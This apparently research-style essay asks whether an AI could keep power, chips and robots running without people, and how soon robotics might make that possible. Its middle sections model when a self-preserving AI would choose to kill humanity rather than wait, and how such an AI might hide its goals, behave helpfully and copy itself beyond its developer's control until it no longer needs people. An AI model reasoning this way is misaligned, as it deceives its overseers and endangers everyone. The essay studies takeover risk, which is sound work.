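The post mostly discusses whether an AI could simply work out how to replace people. Much of the knowledge behind chip manufacturing is in the heads of engineers, who learned it by working alongside other engineers, and rival companies have struggled to copy it. Good robots wouldn't be enough, since most people have fully capable hands and would still need years of practice to do a chip engineer's job. An AI would need practice too, and AI Impacts thinks people would notice. It is much easier to tell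 that an AI is running a chip factory than to tell whether it is lying about its goals.

People might well notice and not mind, though. Companies already spend heavily on automating factories and warehouses, and one whose AI had learned to run a chip production line would probably present it to shareholders as an achievement. Different companies could automate mining, chip making and power-line repair for ordinary commercial reasons, and the AI would get its practice without hiding anything.

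A reader's comment under the AI Impacts post similarly complains that its author never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side. The commenter suggests imagining the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company who wants to make it easier for an AI to run without people. The finance chief could buy spare parts, solar panels and batteries, or choose a site next to a dam. All of this would look like sensible planning for blackouts.

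### RAND's extinction study

The RAND Corporation's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also concludes that an AI would have to manage without people, but for a different reason. Its first author, Michael Vermeer, who also wrote RAND's study of internet shutdowns and electromagnetic pulses, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change, not whether it would want to.

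An AI that launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to find them. The most plausible way to kill everyone would be to release a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide, which could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

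Vermeer lists four things an AI would need:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that could cause it
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

The last item is on the list because the AI would have to hunt down survivors after society had collapsed. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report says that after enough deaths, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

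The reason AI Impacts gives for an AI not wanting to kill everyone applies only if the AI cares about its own future. RAND's reason also applies to an AI that doesn't mind being destroyed. If the AI released a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people, its data centres would shut down while hundreds of thousands of people were still alive, and it could do nothing more to them.

The greenhouse gases may be an exception. The Sociable gives three minimum requirements for that scenario, which are organising chemical production on a huge scale, concealing it and wanting extinction, but it doesn't include surviving without people. The gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so an AI could in principle have people make and release them, then stop running while the planet kept warming. Vermeer's claim that an AI without all four abilities would fail therefore seems too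 strong. The AI would still have to hide a very large chemical industry from everyone who monitors the atmosphere.

Critics object that a very capable AI might find a method RAND didn't consider, and that an AI could take over without killing many people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed up to about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. If people had already surrendered to an AI, it could kill them off over centuries. These are good reasons not to read the study as reassurance about an AI takeover. But an AI that killed people slowly would still have to replace its maintenance workers before it killed the last of them.

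### How long the power would stay on

One of the few detailed estimates of how long the power grid would run unattended comes from The Straight Dope, a newspaper column that answers odd questions. A reader asked how long the electricity would last if most people turned into zombies. Una's answer, *when the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, draws on months spent in power station control rooms and on consultations with other specialists about nuclear plants and gas pipelines.

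| Source of power in the US and Canada | How long it runs with nobody in charge | How long the fuel lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours for many plants | 8 to 24 hours in the plant's bunkers, 45 to 60 days in the pile outside |
| Natural gas | One to three days, depending on the type of plant | One to three days, until pipeline pressure falls |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | About 500 days between refuellings |
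| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Indefinitely, with normal rainfall |

The grid would fail sooner than most of these power stations, because each station that shut down would make it harder for the others to stay connected. Una guesses that the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours, except for a few rural areas near dams. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power stations shut down within hours even though operators were trying to save the grid.

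The column is informal and about two decades old. Coal supplied half of American electricity then and supplies roughly a sixth now, while gas has become much more important. Gas turbines need less attention than coal plants. Una worked at one station where the turbines ran for three days at a time with almost no supervision. But gas turbines stop when the pipeline loses pressure, so the shift from coal to gas doesn't clearly make the grid more durable.

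A better objection is that Una's estimate assumes nobody is at the controls. An AI that had taken over the control systems could run many of the power stations itself. Una also says that human operators with time to prepare could split the grid into islands so that one failure couldn't bring down the rest, cut off whole districts, and disable alarms that might shut a plant down unnecessarily. Software could do most of this, at least at power stations with modern controls. A nuclear plant might then run for a year or more, and a dam until an essential part broke. Coal plants would be harder to run, because at most of them somebody has to push the coal onto the conveyor with a bulldozer.

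The AI would also need much less electricity than the grid now supplies. Data centres used about 4 per cent of American electricity in 2023. They use more now, but most of the demand would still disappear if the AI disconnected everyone else.

Fuel would then last longer, but not in proportion to the fall in demand. Suppose a coal plant has enough coal for 50 days at full output, and a data centre needs only a tenth of that output. The coal would last 500 days if the plant could run that low, but many large coal plants can't run steadily below about 40 per cent of full output, and at that level it would last only 125 days. Power stations also shut down to prevent damage when they produce much more than people use, so the AI would have to disconnect cities in careful steps.

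If the grid failed anyway, batteries would typically power the data centre for a few minutes while its diesel generators started. Many sites store enough diesel to last between half a day and three days. The generators also need oil and filter changes, often every few hundred hours. A generator running continuously reaches 500 hours in three weeks, so even with unlimited diesel it wouldn't keep going for long without a mechanic.

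Cooling can fail even faster. If the pumps or fans stop, a densely packed AI server may overheat within minutes unless it shuts itself down. Some data centres cool their servers by evaporating water from the city's water supply, which also depends on electric pumps. Some new AI data centres have their own gas turbines and could run without the grid, but they would still depend on a gas pipeline.

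Power lines and transformers would take longer to become a problem. Large transformers aren't interchangeable, as *Solar Storms* points out, so if the AI's only transformer burned out, the AI probably couldn't replace it with one from the next city, even if it had robots strong enough to move it.

### How long the chips would last

Chips last much longer than diesel. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, at five to seven years. But chips don't all fail on the same day, and how many are left depends on the yearly failure rate:

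chips left = chips at the start × (1 − yearly failure rate)^years

If one million chips failed at a rate of 9 per cent a year, about 389,000 would still work after ten years. Meta recorded faults at about the same annual rate in 2024 while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, with 220 faults in GPUs or their memory over 54 days. But these were faults that interrupted the training, and some of the chips may have worked again after a restart.

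Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years, provides a much longer record. *SSH-Net* (2026) examines first failures in cleaned data on 19,319 of Titan's GPUs. In 3,093 cases the cause was a memory error that the chip couldn't correct, and in 1,127 the GPU lost its connection to the rest of the machine. Together, these failures affected 22 per cent of the GPUs. That would be about 3.5 per cent a year if every GPU had run for the full seven years, but some must have run for less time, so the true rate is higher. If they ran for four years on average, it would be about 6 per cent.

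*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a far higher failure rate for the same supercomputer. It reports that Titan's GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, and derives a rate of about 0.3 a year, meaning that about 26 per cent of the remaining chips fail each year. This is hard to reconcile with the lower rates, because an average life of 2.8 years and a constant failure rate would mean that about 92 per cent of the GPUs failed within seven years. The 2.8 years may be an average over only the GPUs that failed, which would leave out the large majority that didn't. The lower rates seem more believable.

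| Yearly failure rate | Where it comes from | Left after 10 years, out of 1 million | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Titan, if every GPU ran for seven years | 700,000 | 490,000 |
| 6% | Titan, if GPUs ran for four years on average | 539,000 | 290,000 |
| 9% | Meta's faults while training Llama 3 | 389,000 | 152,000 |
| 15% | AI Impacts, taking six years as the average life | 197,000 | 39,000 |
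| 26% | *GATE* | 49,000 | 2,400 |

None of these rates comes from an abandoned data centre. Titan had technicians, and newer chips run hotter. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) tracked more recent chips on another supercomputer for two and a half years and estimated that a larger system would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cope with failures. The study measured errors rather than permanent breakdowns, but without technicians even a temporary error could disable a server. Fans, pumps and power supplies also wear out.

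An AI could also make its chips last longer by keeping them cool. The GPUs at the top of Titan's cabinets failed sooner than those at the bottom, probably because the cooling air had warmed up by the time it reached them.

Electricity would probably run out long before chips. Suppose the AI starts with a million chips and has enough power for only 10,000 of them after the grid fails. The other 990,000 become spares. At the 6 per cent rate, the AI would need about 600 replacements a year, so the spares would last for more than 1,600 years if they didn't deteriorate in storage. They would deteriorate, and something would have to install them, but the AI could still go years or decades without a chip factory. Premise 3 combines this with the much more urgent need for power and cooling, which have to continue from the first minute.

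### A robot with solar panels

A debate in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) centred on this difference in deadlines. *Foom & Doom 1*, by AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, discusses the possibility that a small team could build a superhuman AI that needs very little computing power. A commenter replied that the robots, chips and solar cells such an AI would use all depend on modern industry, and would stop working within weeks or months without it.

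Byrnes asked what would break without people. He imagined that everyone had died and that one AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, was running on a chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels from nearby houses, and each set would support another copy of the AI. They could also build more robots from scrap and repair one another. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and the AI would take very good care of its chips because it couldn't yet make new ones.

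The commenter answered that the power stations would fail, probably within days, and that the AI would have no electricity after two weeks at most. He cited two Reddit threads, but Una's estimate is similar. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panels so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. Many rooftop systems switch off in a blackout, but he thought a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and some wiring. The commenter said he hadn't realised that the AI had no connection to the grid, and agreed that in that case it could rebuild industry, though painfully and slowly.

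Byrnes and the commenter had different AIs in mind. Byrnes expects a future kind of AI that could run on a single chip, while the commenter expected the first dangerous AI to need much more than that. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that today's most capable systems rely on expensive chips and on large data centres that need a lot of power and cooling. It adds that this dependence would shrink if capable AI needed fewer resources.

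Rough arithmetic suggests that an AI would be much easier to power without people if it needed little computing hardware. A server with eight recent AI chips, which can just about hold a model with a trillion parameters, draws about 10 kilowatts. A 400-watt solar panel in a sunny place averages about 80 watts around the clock, so the server would need 125 panels, or the roofs of about six houses. Two or three electric-car batteries would power it overnight, but not through a cloudy week. One or two capable robots could probably set this up. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would need nearly 1.6 million panels, which two robots couldn't collect before the diesel ran out.

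The AI would therefore have to run on a tiny fraction of its former computing power for a long time, and a few servers might not be enough to work out how to rebuild. Byrnes believes that human-level intelligence won't need much computing, so he isn't worried about this. Someone who expects an AI to need thousands of chips just to control its robots should conclude that it would be unable to rebuild.

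The robots would be a problem too, since they have to build replacements faster than they break. Suppose each robot has a one in three chance of being wrecked before it has built a copy, and otherwise there are then two robots facing the same odds. If x is the chance that the descendants of one robot eventually die out, then

x = 1/3 + 2/3 × x²

and the solution is x = 1/2 (x = 1 also solves the equation but is not the answer here). With two robots at the start, the chance of failure is a quarter. With ten it is about one in a thousand, as long as the robots don't all share the same weakness. If robots were more likely to break than to finish a copy, the whole group would be certain to die out eventually, however many there were to begin with. A robot made of car parts may well be worse at building robots than the one that made it, so the odds could deteriorate with each generation.

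Byrnes also thinks the AI could make chips more simply than people do. Today's factories use extremely complicated machines because these produce chips quickly and cheaply. An AI with no competitors could draw the circuits with electron beams, which is far slower but needs simpler equipment, and make up for the slowness by filling enormous warehouses with machines. This is plausible for that one step, but the AI would still need very pure silicon, special chemicals and clean rooms, and nobody has tried to make advanced chips without the rest of industry.

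### How sure would the AI have to be?

AI Impacts says that an AI would be gambling with its future if it killed everyone before testing whether it could survive without them. That is true, but some AIs might accept the gamble. Such an AI could act before it had a working chip factory if it had a good enough chance of building one before its chips wore out.

How good the chance has to be depends on what happens if the AI waits. Suppose the AI cares only about staying in existence to pursue its goals. Let s be the chance that it would survive and rebuild if it killed everyone now. Let h be the chance, in each year of waiting, that people shut it down or replace it, and let T be the number of years until it could look after itself. Its chance of surviving the wait is (1 − h)^T, so attacking now is the better choice for it if

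s > (1 − h)^T

If the wait T is ten years and people have a 5 per cent chance of stopping the AI each year, the AI has a 60 per cent chance of getting through the wait. An AI that estimated its chance of surviving without people at only 30 per cent would therefore wait. If people instead have a 20 per cent chance of stopping it each year, its chance of getting through the wait falls to 11 per cent, and the same AI would attack.

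This is awkward for people who want to control AI, since better oversight raises h. But better oversight would also lower s, by making a successful attack less likely. On today's evidence s is very low, because no AI has kept even one power station running without people. Companies also routinely replace their models with newer ones, and an AI that expected to be gone in a year would have little reason to protect a power grid it would never use. But it would usually have better options than killing everyone. It could try to copy itself to computers its developer didn't control, or it might expect its successor to have similar goals.

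A very cautious AI might never attack, because it could always imagine some part of the production chain that it hadn't tested. But nobody knows how to make sure that an AI is that cautious, and one that overestimated its abilities would attack too early.

### AIs that the argument wouldn't stop

The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals, and AI Impacts admits that it might not. Without them, an AI wouldn't care whether it was still running next year. AI Impacts replies that such an AI would also have less reason to kill people, since the usual worry is that an AI pursuing distant goals would seize resources and remove threats. This reply is reasonable for an AI acting on its own initiative.

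The argument is less reassuring when a person gives the AI its goal. In 2023 somebody told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It searched the web for information on nuclear weapons, posted some threats on Twitter and achieved nothing. A much more capable agent with the same instructions might have no plans beyond finishing its task, in which case losing power afterwards wouldn't deter it. AI Impacts itself mentions that some people kill others and then themselves. RAND's argument is more useful against an agent like this, because the agent would need electricity until it had killed the last survivors, whether or not it wanted to outlive them.

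An AI could also destroy the systems it depends on by mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophic behaviour doesn't require malice and could result from badly specified objectives, unexpected behaviour in new situations or careless use by people. An AI trying to disable a rival's data centre, for instance, might cause a blackout that spread much further than it had predicted and cut off its own electricity too.

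Something similar has already happened on a tiny scale. When OpenAI's agents overloaded a piece of the company's software in July 2026, they seem to have lost their own access to the internet for several days. They were pursuing their goals quite cleverly, but they still broke something they were using.

A mistake by an AI would be unlikely to kill everyone. Vermeer says that none of the extinction scenarios his team studied could happen by accident, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence of severe disruption isn't evidence of extinction. But a mistake could still kill a great many people. If an AI wrecked the electricity supply of several continents, the AI would soon stop running, but the transformers would stay broken, and people there would be without clean water within days and food within weeks.

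### A reason to wait

The argument works well for an AI that has long-term goals, plans carefully and has a good chance of surviving if it does nothing. In 2026 such an AI would be foolish to kill everyone, because it couldn't keep its data centres running for long, and a few servers on solar panels would give it a poor chance of rebuilding. But this only gives it a reason to wait until it has better robots, its own power supply or perhaps microscopic machines that could do the work.

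While it waited, the AI would have good reason to be helpful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI that aimed to preserve itself could rationally hide its goals while it was weaker than people, and that any deal with it would probably last only until it could take over. It could also gain influence in the meantime, for instance by paying people to work for it.

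People couldn't learn much from an AI's good behaviour while it still needed them. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI would kill them once it no longer did. If a safe AI and a dangerous one that was waiting were equally likely to behave well for the next five years, people should still put the chance at 10 per cent after five peaceful years. By then, they might have built many of the robots and automated power stations that the dangerous one was waiting for.

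## When AI systems could maintain themselves

An AI that planned to outlive people would have to wait until robots and factories could do people's work. Estimates of when that will happen range from within ten years to never, and most of the disagreement is about robots and factories rather than how intelligent AI will become.

### What self-sufficiency requires

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a test for when AI no longer depends on people. AI systems are self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. This would require enough physical infrastructure, including chips, power stations, the industry that makes both, and robots to run it all.

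The test covers maintenance, replacement and expansion. Maintenance means repairing power lines, cooling systems and buildings so that existing chips keep running. Replacement means making new chips, transformers and robots as the old ones wear out. Expansion means adding to the stock of this equipment. Cotra thinks the AIs might begin expanding by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine more quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build more data centres and power stations. To keep growing, they would also have to find new materials when old sources ran out, and cope with solar storms and their own pollution.

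An AI could outlive humanity without being self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, which requires that it be able to grow. If it had a million chips and lost 6 per cent of them a year, it would need 60,000 new ones a year to replace them. If it had only a crude factory that made 20,000 a year, its stock would shrink towards about 333,000 chips, where production would match losses.

An AI's self-sufficiency depends on what people have already built and handed over, as well as on what the AI can do. An AI might be clever enough to run every power station and chip factory while people still do nearly all the repairs. If everyone then died, it would have to build its robots before the electricity failed, which might happen within days. The same AI in a world with ten million capable robots might keep running without interruption.

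Cotra doubts that such a gap would last long. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can, so she thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay them by a couple of years at most. That is believable for AI companies, which already automate much of their own research, but less so for electricity companies, since American utilities are holding back AI whose outputs they can't audit.

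People may not notice when AI becomes self-sufficient. Cotra expects an ambiguous period when AIs do most of the research, many robots are at work, and people do odd jobs throughout the production chain. Nobody would know how many of those people the AIs could do without, because nobody would test it by removing them all.

A later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, defines three levels of automation that help explain why. A sector reaches "adequacy" when its machines can produce anything at all without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because without people every tractor would sit idle. Adequacy is easy to miss because AIs that could barely do the work alone would do it far worse than people and AIs together, so no company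 would let them try.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra debated her forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (*Asterisk*, 2026). She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

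Lee bases his view partly on a prediction he got wrong. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots are still rare. Waymo's self-driving taxis work, but it will take years to build enough of them to replace most taxi drivers. Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent.

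Lee and Cotra disagree first about whether today's robots are limited more by their hardware or their software. Lee points to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. Others answer that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes. Cotra thinks software is the bigger problem.

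Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives some evidence for her side in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He notes that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Since the late 1940s, people have also handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms. A good enough brain can evidently do a lot with a crude hand. But many amputees have a second, healthy hand, and operators use remote arms for jobs that suit them, so these examples don't show that crude hands could do every job in a chip factory or a mine.

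Lee partly concedes the point about hands. He says that if robots were cheap and reliable, people could get plenty of work out of clumsy ones by redesigning machines with bigger knobs. He is more worried about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a person can work for decades.

How much breakdowns matter depends on how long repairs take. If robots work for 168 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes 20 hours of another robot's time, repairs use up about 12 per cent of the fleet's work, and the fleet could still run a power station. If each repair took 168 hours, the robots would do nothing except repair one another. In Lee's example, a robot with a worn elbow motor has to go back to the factory, which adds transport and spare parts to the work.

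A different problem with chip factories, which AI Impacts also described, is that much of the knowledge needed to run them is in their engineers' heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

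Her first answer seems better than her second. Trial and error is slow in a chip factory, because a wafer takes roughly three months to go through production. An AI that needed ten full runs to find the right settings would take about two and a half years, and it would have to keep the electricity on throughout. An AI that had worked beside the engineers for years could start with the right settings.

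Lee questions how profitable it would be to replace those engineers, since factories have already automated most of the routine work. Collier answers that a shortage of trained staff makes it harder to build factories in the United States, and Cotra adds that AI companies will soon want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agrees that building more factories would be profitable. So there is real pressure to record what the engineers know, even if their salaries are a small part of a factory's costs.

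Work in mines, in forests and on telephone poles may be harder to automate than work in chip factories, because it consists of small, awkward jobs in thousands of places, and no single job is valuable enough to justify its own robot. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these jobs, much as language models learned to write essays, converse and program all at once. Lee expects robots to do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, with a person there to do the rest.

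He also expects that last 1 per cent to stay human for a long time, because a robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid one but needs somebody to bring it parts. A company that can hire that person has little reason to spend millions on replacing them. This would change if automation spread so far that firms competed for the few people who could do the remaining jobs, because their wages would rise and automating their work would save more money.

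Lee and Cotra largely agree on what to watch. Lee would move towards Cotra's view if companies started making large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoid robots. Cotra would also watch how far robots of any kind take over the AI production chain. She would expect a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years.

### How many people does AI need?

For now, it is more useful to ask how many people AI needs than whether it needs any. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently sustain the world's AI systems, and Lee doesn't dispute this, but nobody has counted them. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole production chain, record what people and robots do at each stage, and track how the number of people changes.

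She thinks that millions of robots might one day need only thousands of people to help with the jobs they can't manage. Lee doubts that thousands could ever be enough as long as robots need any help, because the jobs are so scattered. He isn't sure whether the number would be millions, tens of millions or more.

A rough calculation supports him. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for shifts, holidays and illness. If the chain had 20,000 mines, factories, substations and repair depots, and robots did everything at each site except the work of one such post, the chain would still need about 100,000 people. To need only thousands, it would have to have far fewer sites, or robots that could run most sites alone.

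An AI might accept fewer sites. The figure of 20,000 sites is invented, and it describes a supply chain that serves a growing industry with many competing companies. An AI that only wanted to survive could keep one mine for each mineral and a few power stations. Cotra's guess of tens of millions of people is for the present AI population, and a smaller population would presumably need fewer.

The workers' skills matter as well as their number. An AI with enough technical knowledge could direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, so it would not need experienced chip engineers. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes people would refuse. Once an AI needed only a few thousand workers, a hostile one might recruit enough through threats or persuasion.

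Going from 20 million people to 10,000 takes 11 halvings. That would take 11 years if the number halved every year, and 55 if it halved every five years. These timelines happen to be close to the forecasts of Cotra and Lee, but nobody knows the actual rate. The number may even be rising now, because companies are building data centres and power stations so quickly.

### Counting robots

A simple sum shows how long it could take to make enough robots. Cotra mentions production of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and so does Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*. If production starts there and doubles every year, the total number made after n years is

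10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The total passes ten million after 10 years and 100 million after 14, before counting breakdowns.

Production is already higher than that. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Counts for the first half of 2026 vary:

- The research firm Counterpoint counts just over 22,000 and expects more than 50,000 for the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026).
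- Smart Analytics Global counts about 19,100 and expects around 60,000, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).
- The market researcher IDC counts nearly 25,000, as Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports.
- The head of a Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000 from China alone, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

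Some of the difference may come from how "humanoid" is defined. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) describes a dispute between the two largest makers over whether a robot with a humanlike torso and wheels counts.

A reasonable starting figure is therefore 50,000 robots in 2026. There seems to be no published measurement of how long a humanoid robot lasts in continuous use, but Todd assumes three years of working day and night. With both figures and a doubling every year, the sum becomes:

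| Year | Made that year | Total made since the start of 2026 | Still working at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2030 | 800,000 | 1.55 million | 1.4 million |
| 2033 | 6.4 million | 12.8 million | 11.2 million |
| 2036 | 51 million | 102 million | 90 million |
| 2037 | 102 million | 205 million | 179 million |

Breakdowns make little difference here because, when production doubles every year, most robots are new. If each robot lasts L years, the share of all robots built so far that still work is 1 − 2^(−L), which is 87.5 per cent for a life of three years and 50 per cent for one year. If robots lasted only a week and couldn't be repaired, the share would be about 1.3 per cent, and the fleet would reach any given size about six years later than if robots never broke down. Lifetimes would matter much more once production stopped growing, since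 keeping a fleet of 90 million robots that last three years at the same size takes 30 million new ones every year.

Cotra's forecast is possible on the numbers alone. If 20 million people sustain AI today, each working 2,000 hours a year, they work 40 billion hours a year in total. A robot that worked at a person's speed for 8,000 hours a year could replace four people, so five million robots would be enough. By this calculation, that many robots would exist by the end of 2032.

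But today's robots can't do those jobs. According to Counterpoint figures reported in *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año*, about a third of humanoid robot shipments were for entertainment, 27 per cent for research and collecting training data, and under 13 per cent for manufacturing. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 per cent, but that figure might include robots that greet customers.

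Robot production may also double faster or slower than once a year. Denain and Rivière find that humanoid production doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025, but they call this pace anomalous because production started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted robots for research or publicity. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million robots a year by 2030, which implies doubling about every 16 months.

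Manufacturers' targets are a poor guide to how many robots they will build. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Tesla planned to make 5,000 of its Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that by late July 2026 Tesla had not disclosed any verified robots from its new production line. Elon Musk blamed the lack of an existing supply chain, since everything on the robot is new.

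Denain and Rivière judged that the first part to run out would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid robot has 20 to 40 of them, and the world now makes enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Suppliers are expanding, and reducers are easier to make than chips because they don't require clean rooms. However, very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, which might limit how many robots can be built.

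If robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. People would do much of the work of making the robots that replaced them. Producing ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with around 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

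Todd suggests that converting car factories could speed up robot production. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and a car weighs far more than a robot. If the factories could switch, and produced half the weight in robots that they now produce in cars, they might make nearly a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. One of his readers objects that robots need much finer parts than cars, and that the closest comparable machines, such as surgical robots, are still largely hand-made. The reader expects the change to take 20 years. Given the existing production of reducers, that seems too pessimistic for simple robots, though it may be right for ones with human-like hands.

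### Factories that build factories

Robot production could speed up greatly once robots also build the factories. In his article, Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, already exists, but that technology otherwise stays as it is. He says current systems aren't close to AGI.

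Binder starts from American government tables for 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity, ore and machinery goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables show how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. If robots do all the work and nobody consumes anything, an automated economy can put everything it makes into more machines. He uses a method from John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that grows fastest.

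For a single industry the calculation is simple. If machines make enough in a year to replace what wears out and add 50 per cent more machines, with the new ones joining in as soon as they are ready, the growth rate is 0.5 a year and

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate = 0.693 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.4 years

Binder's longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, repeats the calculation for the whole economy and adds one complication at a time. Its growth rates imply these doubling times:

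| What the calculation includes | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months |
| Doubled mining and fuel costs | 16 months | 12 months |
| Construction delays | 18 months | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 36 months | 26 months |

Each row includes everything above it. The cost of robots makes little difference because Binder expects them to be cheap compared with what they produce. He assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour. Working nonstop, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in about six weeks.

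The economy doesn't grow this fast today because there is no point in building factories without workers to staff them. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces equipment that has worn out. An automated economy could make its own workers and spend a much larger share of its output on machines.

The first doubling would be slower, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses energy as a rough measure of the size of the economy and finds that energy production could double about four years after full automation, then again in about two. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions in the first few years. In the third part, Binder lets the automated economy switch to better production methods, including old ones that used more labour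 and less equipment, and gets doubling times of four to eight months.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world, had reached a similar estimate in 2025. Its paper *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages of growth, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots and factories in cycles of about a year, and finally microscopic machines copy themselves in days or weeks.

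Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also approaches the question through robots' earnings. It assumes that a robot replacing a manual worker on $50,000 a year could earn its owner at least five times that, partly because it could work longer hours. At Todd's price of about $100,000, it would earn enough to buy a second robot in about five months. The paper concludes that the number of robots might double within months if owners reinvested the money, and faster if outside investors also contributed. But the price would rise if demand for robots outgrew factories' capacity to make them.

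### What could slow the growth

Advanced chips are one possible bottleneck. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubts that more money could double chip production every year, because the industry is extremely complicated and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replies that chips would be a small share of the equipment an automated economy needed, and that the economy could start more projects to make up for long delays. He also admits that his tables may not reveal a chip shortage because they group chips with a larger industry. This is a serious gap in judging whether AI could maintain itself, since AI needs chips to run and an economy could have plenty of steel but too few chips.

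Fuel could also slow growth. Binder estimates that building an economy four times today's size with current methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Running everything on solar power would lengthen the economy's doubling time to about a year and a half, even with only four hours of battery storage, and he agrees with a reader that this isn't enough storage.

Another of his readers asks who would buy so many products, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others reply that rival countries might build weapons without limit. The question about buyers is reasonable for an economy that serves consumers, but a rogue AI would not need customers because it could use the factories for its own purposes.

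Economists have a more general objection. Jones and Tonetti model the economy as a set of essential tasks in which the weakest links limit total output, so it stays finite even if some tasks produce infinite output. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people.

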